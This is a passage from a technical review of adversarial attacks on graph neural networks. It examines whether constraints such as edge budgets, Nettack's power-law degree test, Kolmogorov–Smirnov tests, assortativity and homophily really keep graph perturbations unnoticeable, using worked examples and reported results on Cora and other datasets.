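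Comparing different attacks at the same rate gives the clearest evidence against the count. Besides Metattack, Jin and colleagues ran the PGD-based Topology attack and DICE, which randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. The table shows the results on Cora.

| Attack | Rate | Edges added | Edges deleted | Clustering | Rank | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.2376 | 2,192 | 83.1% |
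| Metattack | 5% | 226 | 27 | 0.2228 | 2,263 | 76.7% |
| Topology attack | 5% | 255 | 0 | 0.2308 | 2,292 | 71.8% |
| DICE | 5% | 125 | 128 | 0.2165 | 2,208 | 81.6% |
| Metattack | 25% | 981 | 287 | 0.1943 | 2,321 | 38.4% |
| Topology attack | 25% | 1,269 | 0 | 0.1736 | 2,456 | 62.5% |
| DICE | 25% | 625 | 642 | 0.1436 | 2,271 | 75.2% |

At a budget of 25%, all three attacks flipped almost the same number of edges. DICE reduced the clustering coefficient by 40% and Metattack by 18%, but Metattack did by far the most damage to the model. DICE changed the clustering most but the rank least, so the order of the attacks also depends on the measure. An attack that changes clustering more can therefore do much less harm, and the edge count does not distinguish the two attacks. These figures should be treated with some caution because a few rows for defended models in the survey's accuracy tables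 are identical across different graphs, which looks like a copying error. The GCN figures for Cora are not among those rows.

Some recent work still relies on edge counts to keep an attack hidden. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, attack a model that predicts missing edges instead of classes. They limit how many edges the attacker may add or remove, typically in proportion to the size of the graph, and reason that this makes the changes inconspicuous. The Cora figures give little support to this, because attacks with the same budget altered the graph's structure by very different amounts.

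More recent measurements come from research on graph watermarks. A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a graph's owner, and an attacker may change edges to erase it. *Fast In-Spectrum Graph Watermarks* (2025) reports that randomly flipping even 1% of edges in three real graphs sharply reduced the correlation between the old and new rankings of the 1,000 nodes with the most edges. This may overstate the change, because rankings can be fragile when many nodes have similar degrees. Still, the paper describes 10% as an extreme attack that seems to make the graph useless, whereas Jin and colleagues tested rates up to 25%. *Cluster-Aware Attacks on Graph Watermarks* (2025) reports the share of changed edges alongside the change in clustering and in the degrees of connected nodes, because the share alone does not reflect how an attack alters the graph's statistical properties.

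### Whether local budgets solve the problem

A defender of counting could reply that these problems come from global budgets, and that limits scaled to each node's degree would fix them. The adversarial-training experiments by Gosch and colleagues partly support this. When they attacked a GCN on Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, with only a global budget, most of the nodes that the attack caused it to misclassify had gained more new edges than they originally had neighbours. Most nodes in that graph have fewer than three edges, so a few flips are enough to exceed a node's original degree.

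They therefore developed an attack, LR-BCD, that respects both kinds of budget. It ranks the candidate flips by how much they would help the attack and considers them in that order, accepting a flip only if it stays within the global budget and the local budgets of both nodes. Local limits weakened the attack but left it effective. With a global budget of 25%, a GCN's accuracy on PubMed fell from 77% to 39% without local limits and to 53% with them. On Citeseer, it fell from 72% to 38% without local limits and to 45% with them.

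The limits also affected what a model learned from training on attacked graphs. GPRGNN learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. When the researchers trained it on a small social network against attacks with only a global budget, it learned to ignore the edges almost completely. This makes sense because if an attacker can replace whole neighbourhoods, the safest model ignores them. With local limits, the model became robust and still used the edges.

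Neither kind of training was better in every case. On Citeseer, with 25% budgets, the model trained with local limits reached 70% accuracy against attacks that stayed within those limits and 61% against attacks that did not. The model trained without local limits reached 69% and 64%, respectively. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the right set of permitted changes depends on the application.

These results are a good reason to prefer local budgets in training. They are weaker evidence about noticeability, because the researchers did not test whether people or programs could detect the attacks. A limit of half the degree fully protects a node with one edge, but it lets a hub with 100 edges gain 50 unrelated neighbours. On synthetic graphs, *Revisiting Robustness* found that even small local budgets often allow a node's real class to change.

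Local budgets also do not restrict which edges the attacker chooses. Every node in the six-node graph has two or three edges, so a local budget of half a node's degree, rounded down, allows one flip per node. Removing 3–4, adding 1–6 or removing 1–2 uses one flip at each endpoint. The budget therefore permits any one of these changes, although one splits the graph and another halves its average clustering.

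## Keeping the degree distribution the same

Nettack, the targeted attack from 2018, limits the number of flips and also rejects any flip that would noticeably change the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on. Zügner and colleagues chose this property because they considered it the most prominent feature of a graph's structure. They argued that two networks with very different degree distributions are easy to tell apart.

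In many networks, most nodes have few edges and a few nodes have very many. A common model for this pattern is the power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 2, nodes of degree 10 are a hundredth as common as nodes of degree 1. Nettack fits power laws to the clean and attacked graphs and tests statistically whether a single power law could account for both.

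### The test step by step

The test covers only nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ edges. Let $n$ be the number of such nodes in a graph and $S$ the sum of the natural logarithms of their degrees. Nettack estimates the exponent as

$$\alpha \approx 1+\frac{n}{S-n\log\left(d_{\min}-\tfrac12\right)}.$$

It does this for the clean graph $G$, for the attacked graph $\hat G$, and for the two lists of degrees pooled into one. It then calculates a log-likelihood for each of the three, which is higher the better the fitted power law accounts for the degrees. For a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the standard formula is

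$$\ell = n\log(\alpha-1)+n(\alpha-1)\log d_{\min}-\alpha S.$$

The test statistic compares the two separate fits with the pooled one:

$$\Lambda = 2\left(\ell_{G}+\ell_{\hat G}-\ell_{\text{pooled}}\right).$$

$\Lambda$ is close to 0 if one exponent fits both lists almost as well as two. Nettack accepts a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. It compares each result with the original graph, so small changes can't add up to a large one.

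For example, a graph of 1,000 nodes might have 500 nodes of degree 2, 300 of degree 4, 150 of degree 8 and 50 of degree 16, which gives 2,100 edges. With $d_{\min}=2$, $S$ is 1,213.0 and the exponent is 2.238. If an attacker adds two edges between four separate nodes of degree 2, each node's degree rises to 3 and its contribution to $S$ rises by $\log(3/2)\approx0.405$. This increases $S$ to 1,214.6 and lowers the exponent to 2.236. The pooled exponent is 2.237.

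The log-likelihoods of the two separate fits are −1,643.00 and −1,647.35. Their sum is 0.0017 higher than the pooled log-likelihood, so $\Lambda$ is 0.0034 and the graph passes. A third edge of the same kind would raise $\Lambda$ to 0.0077, so Nettack would reject that edge.

### Why the critical value is 0.95

In an ordinary significance test, a researcher rejects the hypothesis that two samples come from the same distribution if the p-value is below 0.05. When the hypothesis is true, the test wrongly rejects it one time in twenty. For large samples, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the p-value is below 0.05 when $\Lambda$ is above 3.84.

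Zügner and colleagues argued that someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing a graph that an attacker has changed than about raising a false alarm. They could not easily calculate how often the test would miss one, but a test that raises more false alarms generally misses fewer real changes. They therefore set the critical p-value to 0.95, which gives the limit of 0.004. At that p-value, the test would flag 95% of pairs of samples drawn from the same power law.

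In the 1,000-node example, the attacker could add 69 edges between separate pairs of degree-2 nodes before $\Lambda$ reached 3.84, but could add only two under the stricter limit.

### A sign error in the published formula

The log-likelihood formula in the 2018 paper differs from the standard one:

$$\ell = n\log\alpha+n\alpha\log d_{\min}+(\alpha+1)S.$$

The last term should be negative, because a power law gives high degrees a low probability. Zügner and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that the plus sign should be a minus, and note that they have also corrected the released code as of December 2021, so the first code release probably contained the same mistake.

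Even with the sign changed, the printed formula has $\alpha$ wherever the standard one has $\alpha-1$, and $\alpha+1$ where the standard one has $\alpha$. It therefore evaluates a power law whose exponent is one higher than the estimate. The table shows how much each difference matters in the 1,000-node example, as the attacker adds edges between separate pairs of degree-2 nodes.

| Edges added | Standard formula | Printed formula with a minus | Printed formula with a plus |
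|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | 0.0034 | 0.0030 | 0.0071 |
| 3 | 0.0077 | 0.0068 | 0.0159 |

The shift in the exponent hardly matters here. The wrong sign more than doubles the statistic, so the attacker can add only one edge instead of two. In a case like this, the mistake makes the test too strict, so any attack that passed the faulty version would also pass the correct one.

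With a minimum degree of 1, though, the wrong sign has the opposite effect. In a sparse graph, the statistic then becomes negative whenever the average log degree changes, which puts it below the 0.004 threshold, so the test would accept any such change. Zügner and colleagues' own experiments probably did not have this problem, because they report that the same statistic showed the degree distribution growing increasingly dissimilar when they switched the constraints off. But anyone who reuses an old copy of the code should check both the sign and the minimum degree.

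### Two running totals

Nettack can check a flip without going through every node's degree, because the exponent and the log-likelihood depend on the degrees only through $n$ and $S$. Adding an edge between a node of degree 2 and a node of degree 8 increases $S$ by $\log(3/2)+\log(9/8)\approx0.52$. The count $n$ changes only if a node crosses the minimum degree. Nettack updates these two totals and recalculates $\Lambda$, which takes the same time however large the graph is. GreatX, a later software library, also keeps these totals and uses them to discard candidate edges that fail the test.

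This shortcut also shows that two graphs with the same average log degree have a $\Lambda$ of exactly 0, even if their degree distributions look quite different. Suppose the 300 nodes of degree 4 in the example became 150 nodes of degree 2 and 150 of degree 8. Since $\log 2+\log 8=2\log 4$, $S$ would stay the same and the graph would pass the test, although it would have 150 more edges than before.

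The logarithm also makes a new edge affect $\Lambda$ much less at a well-connected node. An attacker could take a target of degree 2 and connect it to four nodes of degree 16. The attacker would then have chosen two thirds of the target's neighbours, but $\Lambda$ would be only 0.0024. This attack would pass the test, even though three edges scattered among six low-degree nodes would fail it.

### A companion rule for features

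Nettack can also change node features, such as the words in a paper. Zügner and colleagues considered testing how often each word occurs, but decided this would miss obvious changes. If an attacker puts two words together that have never appeared in the same paper, the word counts barely change, yet a reader might notice the odd combination. A full statistical test would need the joint distribution of all the words, which is too hard to compute, so they used a fixed rule.

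The rule starts from a second graph, in which the nodes are words and an edge joins any two words that have appeared in the same paper. Imagine picking one of a paper's original words at random and moving from it along a random edge of this graph. The probability of arriving at a new word $i$ is

$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $S_u$ is the set of words originally in paper $u$, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have appeared with $j$. The attacker may add word $i$ only if this probability is more than half of the highest possible value, which a word would reach if it had appeared with every word in the paper. Deleting a word is always allowed because it creates no new combinations.

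For example, suppose a paper contains three words, which have appeared with 10, 20 and 1,000 other words. The highest possible probability is $(1/10+1/20+1/1000)/3\approx0.050$, so the limit is about 0.025. A new word that has appeared with only the first word scores 0.033 and passes. One that has appeared with only the second and third scores 0.017 and fails. The rule thus gives most weight to the paper's more specific words, those that have appeared with few others.

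In an experiment on Cora-ML, the rule changed which words Nettack added or removed. With the constraints, the words it changed most often in papers on neural networks included "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian", which had originally occurred 25, 38 and 28 times in that class. Without the constraints, they included "david", which had not occurred in the class at all, and "efforts", which had occurred twice. For papers on probabilistic models, the unconstrained attack used "chemical", which was also new to that class.

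The rule makes strange word combinations less common but does not rule them out. The new word in the example passed even though it had never appeared with two of the paper's three words. An attacker can also add two words that have never appeared with each other, because Nettack compares each new word only with the paper's original ones.

### What the constraints cost the attack

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on its surrogate model, a simplified GCN, with and without the attack's constraints. The constrained attack still succeeded, and when it could change both edges and features, it needed about three changes to make the surrogate misclassify a target.

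They then tested the constrained attack on models trained on the altered graphs. The targets included nodes the surrogate had classified confidently, nodes it had barely classified correctly, and others chosen at random. Each target's budget was its degree plus two. The share of targets that a GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1% on Cora-ML, from 88% to 2% on Citeseer and from 93% to 6% on Polblogs. The attack was less effective against another model, Column Network, which classified 47% of the Polblogs targets correctly.

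These results show that an attack can satisfy both constraints and still be very effective. They don't show exactly how much the constraints weaken the attack, because the comparison with an unconstrained attack covered only the surrogate. That comparison also removed both constraints at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of the degree test from that of the feature rule.

Passing the degree test does little to weaken a targeted attack, because a handful of flips among thousands of nodes barely changes the average log degree. The attacker can make the change even smaller by choosing well-connected neighbours for the target. But if a global attack adds many edges and deletes few, $S$ keeps rising, so the attacker has to balance the additions with deletions.

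### Whether the test's assumptions hold

The chi-squared distribution describes how $\Lambda$ varies for two independent samples from the same power law. The clean and attacked graphs are not independent samples, because they contain the same nodes and nearly all of these have the same degree in both. Degrees within one graph aren't independent either, since every edge adds to the degrees of two nodes.

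This undermines the meaning of the 0.95. Two independent samples would exceed the limit by chance 95% of the time. But an untouched graph compared with itself gives a $\Lambda$ of exactly 0, so the false-alarm rate would be 0% instead of 95%. The p-value also doesn't measure how often the test would miss an attack. The limit of 0.004 is better understood as a fixed cap on how far the average log degree may move.

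The cap also depends on the size of the graph in a way that has little to do with what anyone would notice. For small changes, $\Lambda$ is proportional to the square of the change in $S$, divided by $n$. If the example graph were 100 times as large, with 210,000 edges, the attacker could add 21 edges between degree-2 nodes instead of two, which is only about ten times as many. A budget of 5% would grow in proportion to the graph, from 105 flips to 10,500.

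Nettack also assumes that the degrees follow a power law. Network scientists dispute how common power laws are, and Gosch and colleagues object that not every real graph has one. Nettack doesn't check for one, and its formula gives an exponent for almost any list of degrees, whether or not a power law describes them well. A straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes isn't enough to confirm a power law, because other distributions can look nearly straight too.

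If the degrees follow a power law, $n$ and $S$ contain all the information the degrees provide about the exponent, so the test loses little by ignoring everything else. Otherwise, the distribution can change shape without affecting the average log degree, as in the example where nodes of degree 4 became nodes of degree 2 and 8. Gosch and colleagues removed the test from Nettack for their main experiments because the degrees in their synthetic graphs did not follow a power law. Most nodes in those graphs still had between two and five edges, as in Cora.

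### Swaps that keep every degree

Even a perfect test of the degree distribution would miss some changes, because an attacker can rewire a graph without changing the degree of any node.

In the six-node graph with two triangles, the attacker could replace the edges 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6. Each of the four nodes loses one edge and gains one, so every degree stays the same and $\Lambda$ is 0. But both triangles disappear, and the average clustering coefficient falls from 0.78 to 0. If each triangle was a class, three of the seven edges now connect different classes, up from one.

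Gosch and colleagues make the general argument in an appendix. An attacker can replace any two edges, one between $i$ and $j$ and one between $u$ and $v$, with edges from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. If $i$ and $j$ belong to one class and $u$ and $v$ to another, all four nodes lose a neighbour of their own class and gain one from the other class. Repeating the swap can turn a graph in which most edges connect nodes of the same class into one in which most connect different classes. An attacker could also swap randomly chosen pairs of edges until only the degrees remained of the original structure.

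They also proved that, for two kinds of synthetic graph with two classes, the flips that change a node's most likely class fastest are adding edges to nodes of the other class and deleting edges to nodes of its own class. A swap between the classes does both at all four nodes, so an attacker can make these flips without changing any node's degree.

Keeping only the overall distribution is even easier. Suppose the attacker removes the edge between a target and a neighbour of degree 5, then connects the target to a node of degree 4. The old neighbour now has degree 4 and the new one has degree 5, so the graph has as many nodes of each degree as before. This takes two flips, and the attacker can repeat it for the target's other neighbours.

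Nettack also limits the number of flips, and each full swap uses four, so a small budget prevents an attacker from rewiring the whole graph this way. Zügner and colleagues proposed the degree test to keep the graph looking realistic, and did not claim that it would preserve each node's class. But the swap in the six-node graph is a problem for their purpose too, because anyone who checked for triangles would see that they were gone.

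Gosch and colleagues also tested whether the degree constraint helps preserve classes in practice. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with two classes and power-law degrees. Because they knew the generating process, they could calculate each node's most likely class before and after an attack. They ran Nettack with and without the degree test and measured over-robustness, the part of a model's apparent robustness that comes from keeping its old prediction after the node's most likely class has changed. If the test prevented such changes, over-robustness should have been lower with it.

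The test made almost no difference. This held for budgets of one to four flips, and for budgets equal to the target's degree or its degree plus two. In one setting, a GCN's over-robustness was even higher with the test, but the features there carried very little information about the classes and the surrogate model was only slightly better than guessing, so this exception is weak evidence. The overall result is unsurprising, because an attacker can still replace or outnumber a low-degree node's neighbours under the test.

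### Plots and tables instead of a test

Later papers have often compared degrees without using the test. One reason may be a belief that it is slow. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, attribute the popularity of edge budgets partly to computational complexity, although Nettack's running totals make the degree test quick to compute.

Zhu and colleagues' own attack concentrates its budget on nodes that are easy to misclassify, mainly those with few edges. Flipping 5% of the edges cut a GCN's accuracy from 82% to 66% on Cora and from 78% to 30% on PubMed. To show that the changes were unnoticeable, they plotted the degree distributions before and after the attack. They describe the perturbations as "visually indistinguishable" and conclude that the attack is stealthy.

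A plot can rule out a drastic change, but it is a much weaker check than Nettack's. In the 1,000-node example, adding ten edges between separate pairs of degree-2 nodes would reduce the number of such nodes from 500 to 480. Few people would notice this in a plot, but $\Lambda$ would be 0.085, over 20 times Nettack's limit. A plot also doesn't set a limit in advance, so the attacker judges afterwards whether the two curves look similar enough.

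Tables of exponents have the same weakness. *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that injects nodes to make a model misclassify one class. The number of injected nodes ranged from 3% to 15% of the number in that class. The table shows the power-law exponents the paper reports.

| Graph | Clean | 3% injected | 7% injected | 10% injected | 15% injected |
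|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.932 | 1.926 | 1.918 | 1.911 | 1.902 |
| Citeseer | 2.058 | 2.047 | 2.037 | 2.031 | 2.044 |
| Polblogs | 1.478 | 1.472 | 1.465 | 1.446 | 1.437 |
| Reddit | 1.693 | 1.692 | 1.689 | 1.688 | 1.686 |

Sharma and colleagues inferred from the similar exponents that the degree distributions were similar and the attack was unnoticeable. They also compared other statistics, such as the number of triangles, which rose only from 1,630 to 1,634 on Cora at the highest rate. This is better evidence than the exponent alone, because the exponent doesn't measure how the edges are arranged.

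But whether two exponents are close depends on how many nodes went into each estimate. For two graphs with about $n$ nodes each, the likelihood-ratio statistic is roughly

$$\Lambda\approx\frac n2\left(\frac{\Delta\alpha}{\alpha-1}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta\alpha$ is the difference between the exponents. If the estimates on Cora included all 2,708 nodes, the change from 1.932 to 1.926 corresponds to a $\Lambda$ of about 0.06, well above Nettack's limit of 0.004. On Polblogs, with 1,086 nodes, the change from 1.478 to 1.437 gives about 4.4. This would fail even the ordinary test at the 0.05 level, which has a limit of 3.84.

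## Clustering, degree mixing and homophily as tests

An attacker can rewire a graph without changing any node's degree, so researchers have also tested other properties. Some compare clustering before and after the attack. Others check whether high-degree nodes still connect to each other as much as before, or how similar neighbours are.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two lists of numbers without assuming that they follow a power law or any other particular distribution. For every value $x$, it takes the share of each list that is no greater than $x$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

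$$D=\max_x\left|F_{G}(x)-F_{\hat G}(x)\right|.$$

In the six-node graph of two joined triangles, two nodes have a clustering coefficient of 1/3 and four have a coefficient of 1. Removing the edge 1–2 leaves three nodes at 0, one at 1/3 and two at 1. The share of nodes at 0 rises from none to a half, and the share at or below 1/3 rises from a third to two thirds. The larger gap is the first, so $D$ is 0.5. With only six values in each list, $D$ must reach 5/6 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the test does not flag this change.

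Replacing edges 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6 lowers every clustering coefficient to 0. $D$ is then 1, so the test rejects the change, although the same test on the degrees gives a $D$ of 0.

For two large graphs with $n$ nodes each, the test rejects at the 0.05 level when $D$ exceeds about

$$1.36\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With 1,000 nodes, the KS test's limit is 0.061. In the 1,000-node graph used to illustrate Nettack's likelihood-ratio test, each new edge between two nodes of degree 2 reduces the share of nodes with that degree by 0.002. The KS test therefore accepts at most 30 such edges, whereas Nettack's test accepted only two.

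### How many edges pass both tests

In *Structack*, Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) applied the KS test to both the degrees and the clustering coefficients. The attack of the same name uses only the graph's edges, not its features or classes. It selects poorly connected nodes and adds edges between those whose positions in the graph are least similar, such as nodes many steps apart.

They called an attack unnoticeable if neither test rejected it at the 0.05 level, and tried 13 attack rates from 0.1% to 20%. The table shows the largest number of changed edges that passed both tests, with the attack rate in brackets. The Structack row is for the version that selects the nodes with the fewest edges.

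| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 91 (2.5%) | 126 (2.5%) | 199 (2.5%) | 167 (1%) | 221 (0.5%) |
| DICE | 275 (7.5%) | 253 (5%) | 399 (5%) | 167 (1%) | 443 (1%) |
| Metattack | 36 (1%) | 50 (1%) | 79 (1%) | 66 (0.4%) | did not finish |
| PGD | 366 (10%) | 380 (7.5%) | 399 (5%) | 1,671 (10%) | 177 (0.4%) |
| Structack | 36 (1%) | 38 (0.75%) | 39 (0.5%) | 33 (0.2%) | 132 (0.3%) |

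Hussain and colleagues did not report separate limits for the two tests, but the degree test alone can explain the limit for Structack. Adding $k$ edges with Structack raises the degrees of $2k$ different nodes. If all of these nodes had one edge before, the share of nodes with one edge falls by $2k/n$. Cora has 2,485 nodes here, which gives a limit of 0.0385 for $D$. Adding 38 edges gives a $D$ of 0.031, which passes. The next rate they tried, 50 edges, gives 0.040, which fails. The same calculation reproduces the reported limit on all five graphs.

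The clustering test probably contributed little, although Hussain and colleagues had expected Structack to change the clustering coefficients significantly. A node with one edge has a coefficient of 0, and the coefficient stays at 0 if the node gains a second neighbour that is not connected to the first.

Whether an attack passed the tests had little to do with how much damage it did. At an attack rate of 5% on Cora, PGD passed both tests and lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 75.2%, the largest drop of any attack. Structack failed at that rate, although it lowered accuracy only to about 79%.

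The KS test also depends on how many nodes change, but hardly on how much each one changes. Suppose an attacker picks 30 papers in Cora that have no edges between them and no neighbours in common, and connects every pair. This adds 435 edges, or 8.6% of the total, and gives each of the 30 papers 29 new neighbours. No other paper's degree or clustering coefficient changes, so $D$ is at most 0.012 in both tests. The change would pass both easily, even though anyone who looked at one of the 30 papers would see it.

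As with the likelihood-ratio test, the limit allows a smaller share of edges to change in larger graphs. PubMed has nearly eight times as many nodes as Cora, but Structack could add only about three and a half times as many edges to it. The 0.05 level is much more lenient than the critical p-value of 0.95 that Zügner and colleagues chose.

Hussain and colleagues themselves caution that the comparison is impractical for networks that constantly gain and lose edges, because it ignores natural growth. They suggest using models of how graphs grow, or data that records when each edge appeared. With either, the tester could estimate how much degrees and clustering change in an ordinary week.

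### Degree assortativity

A graph is assortative by degree if well-connected nodes tend to connect to each other, and disassortative if they tend to connect to nodes with few edges. The usual measure is the correlation between the degrees at the two ends of an edge. For an undirected graph, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{i,j} ij\,(M_{ij}-\alpha_i\alpha_j)}{\sigma^2}.$$

To calculate the assortativity coefficient, we treat each edge as two directed edges, one each way. $M_{ij}$ is the share of these directed edges that go from a node of degree $i$ to a node of degree $j$, $\alpha_i$ is the share that start at a node of degree $i$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the starting degrees. The coefficient ranges from −1 (disassortative) to 1 (assortative).

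The six-node graph has seven edges and therefore 14 trips, one in each direction along each edge. Six of these trips start at a node of degree 3. If the degrees at the two ends of an edge were unrelated, about 2.6 trips would go from one degree-3 node to another ($6\times6/14$). Only two do, so the graph is slightly disassortative, with an $r$ of −1/6.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, used this coefficient to compare targeted attacks. Their Degree Assortativity Change (DAC) is the average change in $r$ over many separately attacked targets $t$, relative to the clean graph:

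$$\mathrm{DAC}=\frac{\mathbb E_t\left|r_G-r_{\hat G_t}\right|}{r_G}.$$

They attacked 1,000 nodes in each graph, allowing as many flips for each target as it had edges. The table gives the DAC in percent for GradArgmax (a gradient-based attack by Dai and colleagues), Nettack, and their own attack, SGA, which saves time by searching only a small part of the graph around the target.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Reddit |
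|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradArgmax, direct | 7.9 | 0.29 | 0.42 | not run |
| Nettack, direct | 3.2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | not run |
| SGA, direct | 3.4 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.00025 |
| GradArgmax, influencer | 1.7 | 0.11 | 0.092 | not run |
| Nettack, influencer | 1.6 | 0.094 | 0.081 | not run |
| SGA, influencer | 1.7 | 0.10 | 0.087 | 0.00019 |

Direct attacks changed the coefficient more than influencer attacks did. Li and colleagues attribute this to direct attacks concentrating their flips at the target. Nettack had the lowest values on the three graphs where all the attacks ran, and Li and colleagues credit its test of the degree distribution.

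DAC describes an attack after it has finished but does not restrict it. Li and colleagues suggest adding it to the attack loss, but note that it takes a lot of computation. They also set no threshold for a noticeable change, so readers can use the table to rank attacks on the same graph but not to tell whether any of them would go unnoticed.

The values are also hard to compare across graphs because $r_G$ is the denominator. If $r_G$ is close to 0, even a tiny change gives a high DAC, which may explain the much higher values on Citeseer. The printed formula also gives a negative result for a disassortative graph, so it needs the absolute value of $r_G$.

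Because $r$ is a single number for the whole graph, a targeted attack on a large graph barely changes it. Reddit, a graph of online discussions, has 11.7 million edges. SGA's direct attacks on this graph reduced the share of targets that a simplified GCN classified correctly from 93.8% to 1.2%, with a DAC of 0.00025%.

### Similarity between neighbours

Degrees, clustering and assortativity don't measure what the nodes contain. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) that shuffling the features among the nodes could completely change the graph's meaning without changing its degree distribution. In a citation network, medical papers might then cite mostly linguistics papers.

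They therefore proposed a test of homophily, based on the feature similarity score that Jo and colleagues also use:

$$h_u=\cos(X_u,r_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},$$

where $X_u$ is the feature vector of node $u$, $\mathcal N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours and $d_u$ is its degree. Let $\mathcal H_G$ be the distribution of these values over all the nodes. An attack is "homophily unnoticeable" if

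$$m(\mathcal H_G,\mathcal H_{\hat G})\le\Delta_{\mathcal H},$$

where $m$ is some measure of the distance between two distributions. The definition leaves the choice of $m$ and the limit $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$ open. The KS statistic would be one option for $m$.

The next table compares the statistics on the six-node graph. Suppose papers 1, 2 and 3 contain only the word "neuron", and papers 4, 5 and 6 only the word "gene".

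| Change | Degrees | Average clustering | Assortativity | Average homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.78 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| Remove 3–4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 |
| Add 1–6 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.94 |
| Swap 1–2 and 5–6 for 1–5 and 2–6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.73 |
| Exchange the words of papers 1 and 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.78 | −0.17 | 0.37 |

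The swap changes clustering and homophily but not assortativity, because the new edges join nodes of the same degrees as the old ones. Exchanging the words of two papers changes only homophily. But new edges between papers with similar words hardly change homophily. An attacker could connect hundreds of papers on the same topic to each other, and the similarity between neighbours would stay high.

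### Why injected nodes stand out

Chen and colleagues developed the test for node injection. An attacker who injects a node can choose its features as well as its edges, whereas one who only adds an edge has to connect the target to an existing node whose features are fixed. The most damaging features for an injected node are often very unlike the target's.

Suppose a target has features $x$ and three neighbours with the same features, and every node has the same weight in the sum. Adding an edge to an existing node whose features $y$ are orthogonal to $x$ and of the same length makes the neighbour sum $3x+y$, and the target's homophily only falls from 1 to 0.95. If the attacker instead connects the target to an injected node with features $-5x$, the sum becomes $-2x$ and the homophily falls to −1. Chen and colleagues' setting only requires each feature value to stay between the smallest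 and largest values in the clean graph.

They proved a more general version for a simplified GCN without nonlinear functions. For every edge that an attacker could add between $u$ and $v$, the attacker could instead inject a node, connected to both, that has the same effect on the prediction for $u$. The attacker can then adjust the injected node's features to do more damage, but each step makes them no more similar to $u$'s features, and usually less. Injection can therefore do at least as much harm as adding edges, but it leaves the target less similar to its neighbours.

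A defender can exploit this by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes. GNNGuard, for example, reduces or removes the influence of such edges. In the simplified setting, where a node's class determines its features, Chen and colleagues proved that this pruning makes the injection attack no more harmful than the edge additions it imitates.

### From a limit to a penalty

An attacker can't easily enforce the homophily limit by rejecting one change at a time, as Nettack does with degrees. Since the attack pushes every injected node towards dissimilar features, Chen and colleagues note that discarding each connection that breaks the limit would discard all the injected edges. They instead added a term to the attack loss that rewards similarity:

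$$\min_{\hat G}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{atk}}}h_u.$$

Here $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker values similarity compared with damage. This objective is called the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO).

The penalty is looser than the definition because it doesn't guarantee any limit on the shift. It also rewards similarity without an upper bound, so it could make the injected nodes more like their neighbours than ordinary nodes are. That would be a shift under the definition too.

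Chen and colleagues tested several injection attacks with and without the penalty. The table gives the highest accuracy that any homophily-based defence achieved against TDGIA, an earlier attack that searches for vulnerable places to connect the new nodes. The last row is for a model that ignores the edges.

| Setting | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | OGBN-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7% | 74.9% | 93.2% | 70.8% |
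| TDGIA | 83.4% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 64.5% |
| TDGIA with the penalty | 57.0% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 49.4% |
| Model without edges | 61.8% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 52.5% |

Without the penalty, the best defence nearly cancelled the attack's effect on Cora and Citeseer, but with the penalty, every defence based on homophily did worse than a model that ignored the graph.

The penalty weakened the attacks against an undefended GCN, and a larger $\lambda$ weakened them further. But averaged over all the models compared, the penalty usually helped the attacker. On Cora, for example, it lowered the average accuracy under a PGD-based injection attack from 61.1% to 56.6%.

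Chen and colleagues treat getting past these defences as roughly equivalent to satisfying the homophily limit. The results are therefore good evidence that an attacker can evade filters that detect dissimilar neighbours, but weaker evidence that the injected nodes look normal in other ways.

### Attacks that leave homophily unchanged

Injection doesn't have to damage homophily if the attacker uses realistic nodes. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, attacked models that classify news stories as real or fake from the accounts that shared them. Each graph is a tree of retweets. They connected real users from other trees, so the new nodes had the features of real people.

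They then calculated the same homophily measure for attack budgets of 5% and 25%, and found no significant shift towards lower values. On celebrity news, the larger budget raised homophily for most of the models. No attacked graph contained a homophily value below the lowest one in the training graphs, so a defender who removed nodes below that threshold would remove nothing.

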